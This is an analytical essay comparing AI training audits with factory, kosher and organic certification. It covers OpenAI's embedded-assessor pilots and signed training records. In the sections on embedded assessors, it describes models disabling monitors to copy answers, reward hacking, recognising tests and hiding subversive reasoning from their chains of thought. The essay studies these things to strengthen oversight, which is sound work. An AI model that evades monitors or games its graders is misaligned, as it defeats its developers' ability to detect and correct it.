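The evidence for surprise visits is mixed. In the 16,795 factory audits, unannounced visits turned up only about 0.2 more violations than announced ones, a difference that could be due to chance. *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics* (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2016) examined 8,677 pairs of consecutive audits from the same company. Violations fell by 23 percent by the next visit after an announced audit, and by 19 percent after an unannounced one. Better-trained auditors were followed by more improvement only when the audit had been announced. Hugill and colleagues think that advance notice signals trust and makes managers more willing to learn from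 the auditor.

Brands decided which audits to announce, so other differences between the factories may explain part of the result. But it fits a distinction between helping a company find its mistakes and detecting what it is hiding, which also applies to AI companies. A company that wants help finding mistakes in its data filters will get more from an audit that its engineers expect and have prepared for. An auditor looking for a dataset that the company is hiding should not reveal in advance which servers it will inspect.

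### Why kosher certification works better

Food companies choose and pay the certifiers who check that their products are kosher, meaning that they follow Jewish dietary law, just as Gujarat's factories chose and paid their auditors. Yet Timothy Lytton's *Kosher* (2013) presents the system as a success. It now has more than three hundred private certifiers.

A certifier's supervisors inspect the ingredients and equipment. Where the risk is high, as in meat production, a supervisor may stay on site during the work. Elsewhere, supervisors visit from time to time. The closest counterpart in AI is an embedded assessor.

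Kosher certifiers also depend on one another. A biscuit may contain a flavouring that another agency approved, and if the flavouring turns out to contain animal fat, the biscuit's certifier looks careless too. *Kosher Certification a Model for Improving Private Food Safety Audits* (Food Safety News, 2013) explains that this gives agencies a reason to watch each other's work. AI companies that train on licensed or synthetic data also rely on suppliers' claims, but their auditors do not yet have a similar network of approvals to accept or reject.

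A 2013 scandal in Los Angeles shows that a kosher certifier can lose clients when its supervision fails, though in this case an outsider had to expose the failure. The Rabbinical Council of California (RCC) supervised a shop called Doheny Glatt Kosher Meats. It withdrew its approval after a private investigator filmed boxes of meat going into the shop while the supervisor was away. The Forward, a Jewish newspaper, reported that a rival agency quickly took over some of the RCC's clients, and that the RCC brought in auditors from the Orthodox Union, a large national certifier, to repair its reputation.

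Kosher certification has unusually attentive customers. According to The Regulatory Review's *Could Kosher Certification Improve Food Safety and Nutritional Labeling?* (2013), Lytton credits the 8 percent of kosher consumers who eat only kosher food for religious reasons with often finding mistakes, reporting them to the agencies and warning each other. This makes mistakes more likely to be discovered and more damaging to a certifier's reputation.

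Such customers do not seem to be enough by themselves. New York in the early 1900s had many devout Jewish shoppers and the same religious law as today, but by the estimates The Forward cites, 40 to 65 percent of the meat sold there as kosher was not kosher. Lytton attributes the later improvement to independent agencies that introduced uniform standards, professional training and checks on their own staff.

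Shared religious norms don't seem to be essential either. Lytton's other example of reliable private certification, in *Competitive Third-Party Regulation*, is fire safety, where insurers want accurate testing because they pay for the damage. In both cases, there is a group that loses something when a certifier is wrong and has some way of discovering the error.

It is less clear who would do this for AI. Kosher shoppers can notice when a product labelled milk-free lists milk as an ingredient, and AI users might notice when a model recites a book that its developer claimed to have excluded. But users cannot see what a grader rewarded during training. Large business customers and insurers may have the money and motive to ask for better evidence, though they would still need someone inside the AI company to collect it. Without such pressure, AI auditors competing for the same few clients could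 become lenient, as in Gujarat, rather than reliable, as in kosher certification.

### Five rules for hiring an auditor

The evidence supports some rules better than others.

| Rule | What it could mean for a training claim | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment: someone other than the company picks the auditor | An accreditor draws from a list of qualified auditors | Strong as part of the Gujarat package; nobody has tested it alone |
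| Payment: a common fund pays a fixed fee that covers the work | Developers pay into the fund before they know who will audit them | Strong as part of the same package; moderate from factory audits, where supplier-paid audits reported 8 percent fewer violations |
| Surprise: the company does not know what the auditor will check | The auditor chooses datasets, graders and logs on arrival | Mixed; Short and colleagues found no clear gain in detection, and Hugill and colleagues found slightly more improvement after announced visits |
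| Re-inspection: a second team repeats a random sample of the checks | Another auditor searches the same data or re-examines the same grader | Strong as part of the Gujarat package, where the visits were also unannounced; only a hint of a separate effect |
| Rotation: auditors do not stay with one client for long | The individuals change every few years, and sometimes the firm does too | Moderate, from comparisons without random assignment; Gujarat's three-year limit did not keep audits honest by itself |

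Re-inspection may be easier for AI training than for factories. A chimney's emissions change from week to week, so two auditors can honestly report different readings. If a company has published a commitment to its list of training files and kept those files, two auditors who run the same search should get the same result, and a disagreement would be hard to attribute to changed conditions.

Assigning and rotating auditors would be harder for AI companies. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms worked at the plants in the study. Far fewer organisations could examine the training record of a leading AI model, and a new auditor might need months to understand it. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning a client's books takes a lot of work. Longer assignments would probably suit AI companies too, though they would give auditor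 and client more time to become friendly.

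## Outside assessors inside AI companies

In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let staff from four outside organisations work with the company as embedded assessors. Like a kosher supervisor who stays at the plant during production, an embedded assessor can see some of the process as well as the product. Until recently, companies often gave outside evaluators only a nearly finished model, shortly before release, on which to run their own tests.

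### Why tests of the finished model are not enough

Models trained in very different ways can behave alike. Suppose a model never tries to switch off its monitoring software in a thousand tests. Perhaps no grader ever rewarded it for trying. Perhaps a faulty grader did so for weeks, until engineers noticed and trained the habit away. Or perhaps the model still has the habit but recognised that it was being tested. An evaluator who has only the final checkpoint may be unable to tell which of these happened.

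Test results can be hard to interpret when a model reasons about being tested. Near the end of one model's reinforcement learning, OpenAI ran tests designed by Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers. In some scenarios the model reasoned so elaborately about the test that OpenAI's researchers could not tell whether it thought it was in training. A model can also fail a safety test because it recognises the test and wrongly guesses that the grader wants it to obey every instruction.

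Apollo describes two further problems in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. Much also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where the model runs. Apollo cites an incident earlier in 2026 in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Apollo argues that the problem arose too early in development for any test of the final checkpoint to have caught it.

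Earlier checkpoints let an assessor see how behaviour changed during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026), a joint project of Apollo and OpenAI, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions did what the grader wanted more often. An assessor with only the last version could have found this preference, but not that it had grown during training.

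Other records help explain why behaviour changed. The training data contains the examples the model learned from, and the grader's code shows what could earn a high score. Intervention records list the changes developers made during training, such as removing a faulty task, so they can reveal a problem that left no trace in the finished model. Interviews help an assessor learn which records to request. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots".

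### From the September pledges to the November agreements

Some AI companies have let METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, see more than a finished product. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company provided its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and one public report, which could include non-public information only with the companies' approval.

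In September 2026 the companies' leaders called for pacing the development of the most advanced models, with embedded evaluators as the first step, and committed to giving outsiders "employee-like" access to training, evaluation and deployment. Apollo welcomed this in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), but warned that it might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the companies' decisions.

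Anthropic made its pledge first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, followed on 12 September (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). By 22 September, OpenAI had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle is that the company should have time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it.

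OpenAI made further commitments in the White House accord of 29 September. On 16 November it announced its agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire and presented them as fulfilling those commitments. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, but he points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's much stronger pledge, and he suspects the company is backing away from it.

Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said publicly that the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use. That may well be true, but this is less than employee-like access. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that the access it had negotiated was "not comparable" to employee-like access.

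### What each assessor gets

OpenAI set out the four organisations' different roles in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce is looking for behaviours such as reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the task was meant to require.

| Assessor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, relevant training data, intervention records, monitoring systems and some researchers |
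| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date; a test of its monitors may follow | Samples of that run's checkpoints and of the model's recorded attempts at tasks, plus monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with raw chains of thought; selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
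| Goodfire | What happens inside models, to help OpenAI monitor and debug training | The internal workings of models, which it analyses with its own software |

Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, starting in early December. Transluce accepts no payment for it, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each Transluce staff member on the pilot and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The two intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

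Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can read it before release and request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It can, however, tell readers which requests for access OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. If the two disagree, Transluce can go from its contact at OpenAI to the company's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings.

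Apollo has more time and more people. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its team of six will work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, one on training incentives. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable.

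Conversations with employees come with further conditions. NPR reports that if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This helps keep unconfirmed rumours out of what Apollo publishes, but Apollo may have to ask OpenAI to confirm an employee's complaint about the company, which could reveal who made it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can at least say so.

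Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to people who were not on the list, that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

METR sets its own priorities and decides which searches and experiments to try, within the selected training run and the agreed access. Goodfire's arrangement looks more like consulting, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence.

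### Checking one claim about training

Apollo plans to test specific statements rather than give OpenAI a general grade. Its subject is subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the mechanisms that align or control it or its successors. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence if it is to continue safely. They are:

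1. Training did not incentivize subversion.
2. Rigorous tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not produce any.
3. No model has tried it while in use inside the company.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, the developer could detect that reasoning.

Only the first is a training claim. It could be false without anyone at the company knowing, because a grader can reward subversion by accident. Suppose a model practises coding tasks while a monitor watches for cheating. In 2 percent of its attempts, the model disables the monitor and copies the answers, and it passes 90 percent of those tasks. When it leaves the monitor alone, it passes 60 percent. The grader checks only whether the code passes. In a simplified picture of reinforcement learning, each round of training multiplies the odds of a behaviour by the ratio of the average scores:

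new odds = old odds × (0.9 / 0.6) = old odds × 1.5.

After ten rounds, the model would disable the monitor in about 54 percent of its attempts. Real training algorithms are more complicated, but they also make a behaviour more common when it scores better than the alternatives.

An assessor could refute Apollo's first claim by finding a single task like this one. The assessor would need the model's recorded attempts, their scores and a way to identify the subversive ones. One subversive attempt with a high score would not be enough, since the score might have been for good code. The assessor would have to compare the scores of subversive and honest attempts at the same task.

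The recorded attempts could also show no subversion because the model never discovered that subversion would earn a higher score. An assessor with access to the grader can test for this by writing a few subversive attempts and having the grader score them alongside honest ones. If the subversive attempts score higher, the grader created an incentive for subversion, whether or not the model ever responded to it. Apollo's wording is unclear about whether an undiscovered incentive counts, so it would help if the assessor and the company agreed on that before either sees the results.

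Confirming the claim is much harder because, as with an exclusion claim, the assessor needs a complete list of the tasks and graders, including any that developers removed partway through the run. Even if no grader on the list rewarded subversion, that would not quite be enough. Højmark and colleagues' results suggest that a model can learn a general habit of pleasing its grader, which might lead to subversion in situations where no individual grader rewarded it.

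The first claim also depends on the fourth. Assessors will probably find many subversive attempts by reading the model's reasoning. If the model learned in training to keep such reasoning out of its chain of thought, which can happen when a company accidentally grades the chain of thought, a search that finds nothing is weak evidence. In a careful favourable report, the assessors would therefore state that they examined certain graders in a certain run and found no reward for subversion, and would describe how subtle a case their methods could have detected.

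### The dispute over Apollo's scope

In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen said the company was disappointed by what he saw as an "attempt to influence decision making" during negotiations. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told Axios that the company had "walked the walk" on safety.

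Nightingale sided with Apollo, writing in a memo that the access was less than OpenAI had announced in November and "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had earlier said that the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. The two sides were still negotiating on 5 December.

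Chen's word "initial" allows an innocent explanation. OpenAI had described Apollo's work as having two stages, so it may have meant to start with a small part of the training and add more later. But its announcement promised "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints" for the first stage alone, and one part of one model's training does not seem to satisfy that. OpenAI could answer the criticism by publishing what it intends to provide and when. Because the pilot lasts only four months, a long negotiation would use up time Apollo needs for the assessment.

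The scope of Apollo's access matters a great deal for the claim about incentives. With access to one part of one training run, Apollo could refute the claim by finding a grader there that rewarded subversion, but it could not confirm the claim for the rest of the run or for other models. A randomly chosen part would give some indication of what the rest was like, but if OpenAI picked the part, finding no such grader there would be little evidence about the rest.

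### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In October, METR published a detailed check of the argument for that conclusion, *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. But it reached this view mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

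The review therefore gives a customer little reason to believe any particular claim about how Anthropic trained Claude. A model too weak to cause a catastrophe would pass on these grounds no matter how the company had trained it, and the grounds will no longer apply as models become more capable.

The review does show why private evidence matters. METR saw examples that the public version left out, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In November, METR also published an assessment of how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up model development. According to NPR, that report raised concern about how close leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI by itself. Anthropic evidently lets METR publish findings that are awkward for the company.

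### Secrecy, security and control over publication

The companies have good reasons to restrict access. A training record contains methods that competitors would pay a lot to learn, and an assessor may work with several competitors in the same year, as METR does. Some internal models lack the usual safeguards and will answer dangerous requests. Each account on a company's systems gives hackers another way in. EconoTimes cites a Financial Times report that both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems are highly vulnerable to hackers working for states. Even a well-meaning evaluator could do harm by publishing a way around a monitor before the company had fixed it.

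These concerns justify background checks, company-owned devices, secure rooms and a delay before publication. It is less clear that they justify control over what an assessor concludes. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's earlier contracts, which required assessors to get written approval before publishing their research. The contracts also treated results from unreleased models and the terms of the agreement as confidential.

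OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It listed reports by METR, Apollo and the security company Irregular that had come out after such a review, so it did not block everything. But readers of those reports could not know what OpenAI had asked the evaluators to change. The 2026 agreements improve on this. Transluce has published its main terms, and Apollo made it an essential part of its pilot that it could explain its conditions and limits publicly. Readers of the final reports should therefore have a much better idea of what is missing.

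Transluce's ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend, because it covers every result, including those that would reveal no secret. A company may also be using these models for months before anyone outside has heard of them. The Safety and Security Committee will see the results and may act on them, but the public will have no way to tell whether it did.

When an assessor releases a redacted report, it could publish a hash of the full report the same day as a commitment. If a court or regulator later obtained the full report, it could use the hash to check that nobody had altered it since, and the company would not have had to reveal anything sooner than it wished.

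### How the pilots compare with the rules for hiring auditors

The weakest part of OpenAI's pilots is how assessors are assigned. OpenAI chose all four of its assessors, which the plants under Gujarat's new rules could not do, and in Transluce's case it also approves the individual staff. Mowshowitz considers the four good choices, and they have reputations to protect, but OpenAI also decides whether to invite them back.

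This matters even when the assessor is unpaid, because continued access to the models may be worth as much as a fee to a non-profit that studies advanced AI. Apollo has also worked with OpenAI on several research projects, and long relationships tend to make auditors more lenient. But Apollo risked its access by complaining publicly in December, which is evidence that it has not been lenient so far.

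The arrangements do better on payment. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, and OpenAI's stated policy in 2025 was to offer payment to all outside assessors, some of whom declined, and never to make it depend on the results. But an unpaid assessor has to fund thorough work some other way, and one that relies on the company for computing power can run only the experiments the company is willing to support. A central fund like Gujarat's would avoid both problems.

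Assessors have little chance to surprise OpenAI, because it agrees the scope in advance and decides whether to grant requests for more. METR comes closest to a surprise inspection, since it can choose what to look for within the training run it is assessing. The lack of surprise may not be a serious weakness. The evidence on unannounced factory audits was mixed, and some outside reviews work well because the company cooperates. For example, before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI had outside experts review how it estimated the harm someone could do by retraining them. It changed its method in response and explained in writing why it rejected some suggestions. This kind of review would be much less useful if the company were hiding a grader.

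Nobody has announced plans for a second team to re-inspect the work of Transluce, METR or Apollo, though Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's own tests. This would be one of the easier gaps to close, because Apollo and METR are both looking for misbehaviour that arose in training. OpenAI could give both teams the same few hundred attempts, drawn at random from one run, and let them compare which ones they marked as subversive. If their lists differed widely, neither team's finding of "no subversion" would deserve much confidence.

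## Chain of custody: tracing inputs and checking that quantities add up

An assessor inside an AI company can read every file in a training run and still not know where the files came from. Food and timber certifiers have the same problem, because a product changes hands many times after it leaves the farm or the forest. They use chain of custody to link the finished product to its source, and they check quantities, which can expose a business that sold more certified goods than it ever had.

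### Four custody models

Palm oil travels in bulk, so keeping certified oil apart from other oil costs money. The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil, which runs the best-known palm oil certification scheme, lets companies choose among four custody models. Suppose a refinery buys 30 tonnes of certified oil and 70 tonnes of ordinary oil.

Under the identity preserved model, all 30 tonnes come from one certified mill, and every business that handles them keeps them apart from other oil, so a buyer can infer which mill the oil came from. Under the segregated model, the refinery can mix oil from several certified mills but can't add uncertified oil. The buyer still knows that all of the oil is certified, but not which mills supplied it.

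Under mass balance, the refinery can pour all 100 tonnes into one tank, as long as it sells no more than 30 tonnes as certified. If the oil mixes evenly, every bottle contains 30 percent certified oil, with or without the label. The buyer can infer that certified growers produced as much oil as the refinery sold under the label, but not that their oil is in this particular bottle.

Book and claim separates the certificate from the oil. The growers sell their 30 tonnes as ordinary oil and sell 30 credits separately, perhaps to a soap maker on another continent. The soap may contain no certified oil. Someone who buys it can infer only that the soap maker paid certified growers for credits. Renewable electricity certificates work the same way, since a factory can't choose which power station supplies its current.

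The Forest Stewardship Council has similar rules for timber. Its "100%" label requires wood entirely from certified forests. A sawmill using the council's credit system can put the "Mix" label on a share of its output that matches the certified wood it bought.

Which chain-of-custody model is good enough depends on what the buyer wants. A buyer who wants more forests managed well may get as much from book and claim as from segregation, at a lower price, but one who wants to keep a substance out of their own food needs physical separation. A claim that certain data was excluded from training also requires separation, because an AI model trained on a mixture learns from all of it.

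### Randy Constant's grain

American organic rules require physical separation, but a customer buying a truckload of organic corn mostly has to rely on the paperwork. Randy Constant, who farmed in Missouri and owned a grain brokerage in Iowa, exploited this for years. He told customers that his grain came from his own certified organic fields in Missouri and Nebraska.

*Field of Schemes Fraud Results in Over a Decade in Federal Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Iowa, describes three ways a grain seller cheated. He bought ordinary grain from other growers and resold it as his own, he mixed ordinary grain with organic grain, and some of his certified fields had received prohibited chemicals. Between 2010 and 2017 he sold more than 11.5 million bushels of grain, over 90 percent of it falsely labelled. In 2016 alone his sales equalled about 7 percent of all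 comparable organic corn grown in the United States and 8 percent of the organic soybeans. Most of the grain went to feed chickens and cattle, whose meat was then sold as organic.

Those sales were far too large for his land, as Ian Parker reported in The New Yorker (the article also appears on Farming Portal as *The Great Organic-Food Fraud*). Glen Borgerding, an agronomist, had helped Constant set up an organic soybean farm in the late 1990s. Years later, a customer named Bushman asked Borgerding how much corn Constant's company had been growing in Missouri. Borgerding said about 1,500 acres, but Bushman had been buying far more corn than that much land could produce.

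At 150 bushels an acre, a good organic yield, 1,500 acres produce 225,000 bushels of corn a year. Constant was selling roughly 1.5 million bushels of grain a year, which would take 10,000 acres if it were all corn, and more if some were soybeans, which yield much less per acre. He also claimed to have fields in Nebraska, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but anyone who added up his sales would have had good reason to ask where the other land was.

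For a long time, nobody seems to have checked whether the quantities added up. Each customer saw only its own deliveries and a valid certificate, which did not state how many bushels the fields could produce. Roseboro (2021), in *New Yorker magazine article cites The Organic & Non-GMO Report*, recalls warnings about the brokerage as early as 2007, when soybeans failed a test for genetic modification, which organic rules prohibit. The seller answered, "We had the paper trail."

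The fraud may have started well before the period in the criminal case. Real Organic Project's *The Great Organic Food Fraud* dates it from 2001 to 2018 and puts it at a quarter of a billion dollars, while Constant admitted that the scheme involved $142 million in grain sales. The Organic Trade Association accuses Parker of neglecting the facts to tell a good story, but agrees that this was the largest organic fraud in the country. The figures from the criminal case are the safest to use.

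A quantity check would have exposed the grain that Constant bought from others, because it added to his sales without adding to his land. The check would have done little to reveal his use of chemicals, because a sprayed field yields at least as much as an organic one, so the totals would have looked normal. Catching that kind of cheating takes field visits or residue tests.

### What the 2024 organic rule requires

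In a scandal separate from Constant's, false organic grain reached the United States through Turkey. A former head of the federal organic programme told Oregon Tilth, an organic certifier, that certifiers had followed every procedure and checked all the documents. The documents were false. Oregon Tilth also quotes a consultant, Gerald Herrmann, who argues that certifiers have to establish a field's yield and link it directly to an acreage, or fraud remains possible.

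The Department of Agriculture responded with its Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule, which it published in January 2023 and which businesses had to follow by 19 March 2024. The rule requires certification for many brokers and traders who previously didn't need it. This closes an obvious gap, since Constant sold much of his grain through a brokerage.

Every organic shipment that enters the country now needs an electronic import certificate from a certifier, which customs officers can check against the cargo. Before the rule, the organic programme did not require or check these certificates at ports. At the time of Oregon Tilth's article, the programme had 35 staff and a $9 million budget to oversee the entire label.

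Certifiers must also carry out two exercises when they inspect a business. In a trace-back, the inspector picks a product and follows its records back through each purchase to the source. In a quantity check, the inspector compares the total amount of organic goods that came in with the total that went out. If a flour mill bought 500 tonnes of organic wheat, which normally yields 400 tonnes of flour, invoices for 450 tonnes of organic flour need an explanation. A trace-back could miss the extra 50 tonnes if the inspector happened to pick a sack that really was organic. The quantity check would reveal the excess, but not where it came from.

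Finally, certifiers must make unannounced visits to at least 5 percent of the operations they certify each year. The evidence on surprise factory audits is mixed, so it is unclear how useful these visits will be, but they are more likely than scheduled visits to catch a farmer who sprays at night.

It is hard to tell how much fraud the rule has prevented. A rise in the number of cases could mean more fraud or better inspectors, and a fall could mean less fraud or worse inspectors. Random repeat inspections like those in Gujarat would give a better estimate.

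The costs are easier to see. Fortune (2025) reported that organic acreage, which had once passed 5 million acres, had been declining for several years. Shannon Ratcliff, who co-owns an organic farm in New York State, blamed the aftermath of the Iowa fraud case and the work that came with it. The new rule can't explain the whole decline, because it had been in force for only fourteen months by then, and converting a farm to organic methods is expensive anyway. But her complaint is a fair warning to anyone designing similar checks for AI that honest producers also have to pay for the records, and small ones may find them the hardest to afford.

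### A signed record of a training run

An AI company can keep much better records than a farmer, because its materials are already files. Using the list of recordable claims from Tan and colleagues, it might build a signed training record in five steps:

1. It computes a hash of every data file and writes down the name, version and hash of each dataset, along with how often the training program will draw on it.
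2. It records the exact version of the training code, the software it runs on, and settings such as the batch size and random seeds.
3. It trains the model and records the type of chip, the start and end times, and a hash of the logs.
4. It adds a hash of the final weights to the same document, which ties the record to that model.
5. It signs the document with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is the company's and that nobody has changed the record since.

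A business that downloads the model can hash the weights and compare the result with the signed record. Tan and colleagues want companies to run this comparison automatically before they use an outside model. Their proposed system would let a model through, block it, or quarantine it if evidence is missing. They have published the design and a plan for testing it, but no results yet.

Step 1 would be clumsy if an auditor had to fetch a hundred million hashes to check one file. A Merkle tree solves this by combining hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses such trees, along with a ledger in which each entry depends on the hash of the one before, to make records of who supplied which data hard to change unnoticed.

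As a toy example of the tree, suppose the fingerprints are two-digit numbers and the company combines each pair by adding three times the left number to five times the right and keeping the last two digits. A real tree would use SHA-256 instead.

| Part of the tree | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | From the file | 12 |
| Licensed books | From the file | 47 |
| Computer code | From the file | 30 |
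| Model-written answers | From the file | 81 |
| Web pages and books | 3 × 12 + 5 × 47 = 271 | 71 |
| Code and answers | 3 × 30 + 5 × 81 = 495 | 95 |
| Root | 3 × 71 + 5 × 95 = 688 | 88 |

Before training, the company publishes only the root, 88. An auditor later wants to confirm that a particular file of licensed books was on the list, so the company provides that file and two numbers, 12 and 95. The auditor computes the file's fingerprint, 47, combines it with 12 to get 71, and combines 71 with 95 to get 88, which matches the published root. If someone had altered the books so that their fingerprint became 48, the auditor would have computed a root of 3.

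The auditor never saw the web pages, the code or the model-written answers. The proof also stays short for large collections, because doubling the number of files adds only one number to it. For a million files, the auditor needs about twenty numbers.

Proving that a file was absent is harder. If the company sorts the files by fingerprint before building the tree, it can show that the two files on either side of where the missing file would be are adjacent. But this rules out only an exact copy. A pirated novel with one comma changed has a different fingerprint, so a company could prove that one version was absent while training on another.

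A signed record, like any commitment, may contain entries that were false from the start. Xu and colleagues say that their system protects the integrity of records but does not prove that anyone did the computation correctly. In the example, somebody typed the label "licensed books". The company could have put pirated novels in that file, or trained on a fifth file that it never added to the tree, and the root would still be 88. A signature also doesn't show that this data produced these weights. An auditor would need to replay some of the training to test that.

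An auditor could also compare an AI company's tree with records from other parties. A publisher that licensed 40,000 books to the company, for example, would have its own contract and delivery records. If the company listed 60,000 books from that publisher, someone would have to explain the other 20,000. This quantity check is harder to cheat than one based only on the company's records, because two businesses with different interests would have to agree on the same false number.

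### Where custody breaks

Most training data doesn't come with a supplier's record of its origin. A company's crawler can log the address of every page it copies and the time it copied it, and the company can sign that log. But if a website has copied a novel without permission, the log will contain the website's address and no information about the novelist.

Ready-made datasets have the same problem. The Pile, a public collection of training text from 2020, included nearly 200,000 books from a pirate library under the name Books3, which didn't reveal their source. Shayne Longpre and colleagues, in *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), traced more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70 percent of them and often listed the wrong one for others. If a company copied that licence information into its signed record, the record would contain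 the same errors.

Text written by other models is even harder to classify. Suppose a company trains its model only on answers from an older model that learned from pirated books. No copied page went into the new model directly, so it is unclear whether the model counts as free of pirated books. Organic certification faced a similar question, and its standard for meat covers what the animal ate. Prosecutors therefore treated the meat from Constant's customers as falsely organic even when the farmers had done nothing wrong. AI has no agreed rule of this kind, so a company that makes an exclusion claim should state whether it covers the older model's training data.

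The chain of custody can also break when a company trains a new model from the weights of an older one. The new training record may be complete and correct, yet leave out trillions of tokens that shaped the starting weights. Organic rules require a three-year wait before land qualifies, but nobody has agreed on a period after which a model's earlier training stops counting. The practical remedy is for each record to include the hash of the starting checkpoint and a link to that checkpoint's own record, as far back as the first random weights, because a single ancestor without records leaves the claim unsupported.

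### Which model fits which data claim

Companies seldom state which custody model they have in mind when they describe their data. The nearest equivalents are fairly easy to find, though.

| Data claim | Closest custody model | What a user may infer |
|---|---|---|
| "We trained on these published files" | Identity preserved | Which files went in, if the hashes match and the list is complete |
| "We trained only on licensed data" | Segregated | Every source had a licence, though not which source taught the model what |
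| "We did not train on your chats" | Segregated | The company kept the chats away from everything that shaped the model |
| "Licensed sources supplied 30 percent of our training tokens" | Mass balance | How much licensed data went in, and nothing about the other 70 percent |
| "We pay publishers and support creators" | Book and claim | Somebody received money, whatever went into this model |

Fairly Trained's label is a segregated claim, although the evidence behind it is a written submission. The claim about chats is stricter than it looks, because a company might keep every conversation out of its training files and still use customers' ratings of those conversations to train a grader, which then shapes the model. A careful auditor would ask separately how the ratings are used.

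Anthropic's list of sources for Claude Opus 5 doesn't fit any of the rows. It names the sources but doesn't give the percentage that came from each. Even mass balance would be an improvement, because Anthropic would then have to publish amounts that an auditor could add up.

### A quantity check on DeepSeek-V3

Training uses chip time, much as growing corn uses land, so an outsider can check whether a company had enough chip time for the training it describes. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model from December 2024, is a useful example because its developers published the numbers. They reported 37 billion active weights, 14.8 trillion training tokens and 2.664 million chip-hours of pretraining on Nvidia's H800 chip.

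The six operations in the usual rule of thumb are about two per active weight, a multiplication and an addition, to predict the next token, and about four more to work out how to adjust that weight. DeepSeek's pretraining therefore took about

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The reported chip-hours come to 9.6 billion chip-seconds. Dividing one by the other gives about 343 trillion operations per second for each chip.

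An H800 can do at most about 990 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so the chips would have been running at 35 percent of that speed. DeepSeek did much of the work with 8-bit numbers, and the same speed is 17 percent of the 8-bit limit, which is twice as high. Both percentages are believable because chips spend a lot of time waiting for data and for each other. Meta reported around 40 percent of the 16-bit limit for its largest Llama 3 model in the same year. A claim of only 400,000 chip-hours would have been clearly false, because each chip would have had to run faster than its 8-bit limit.

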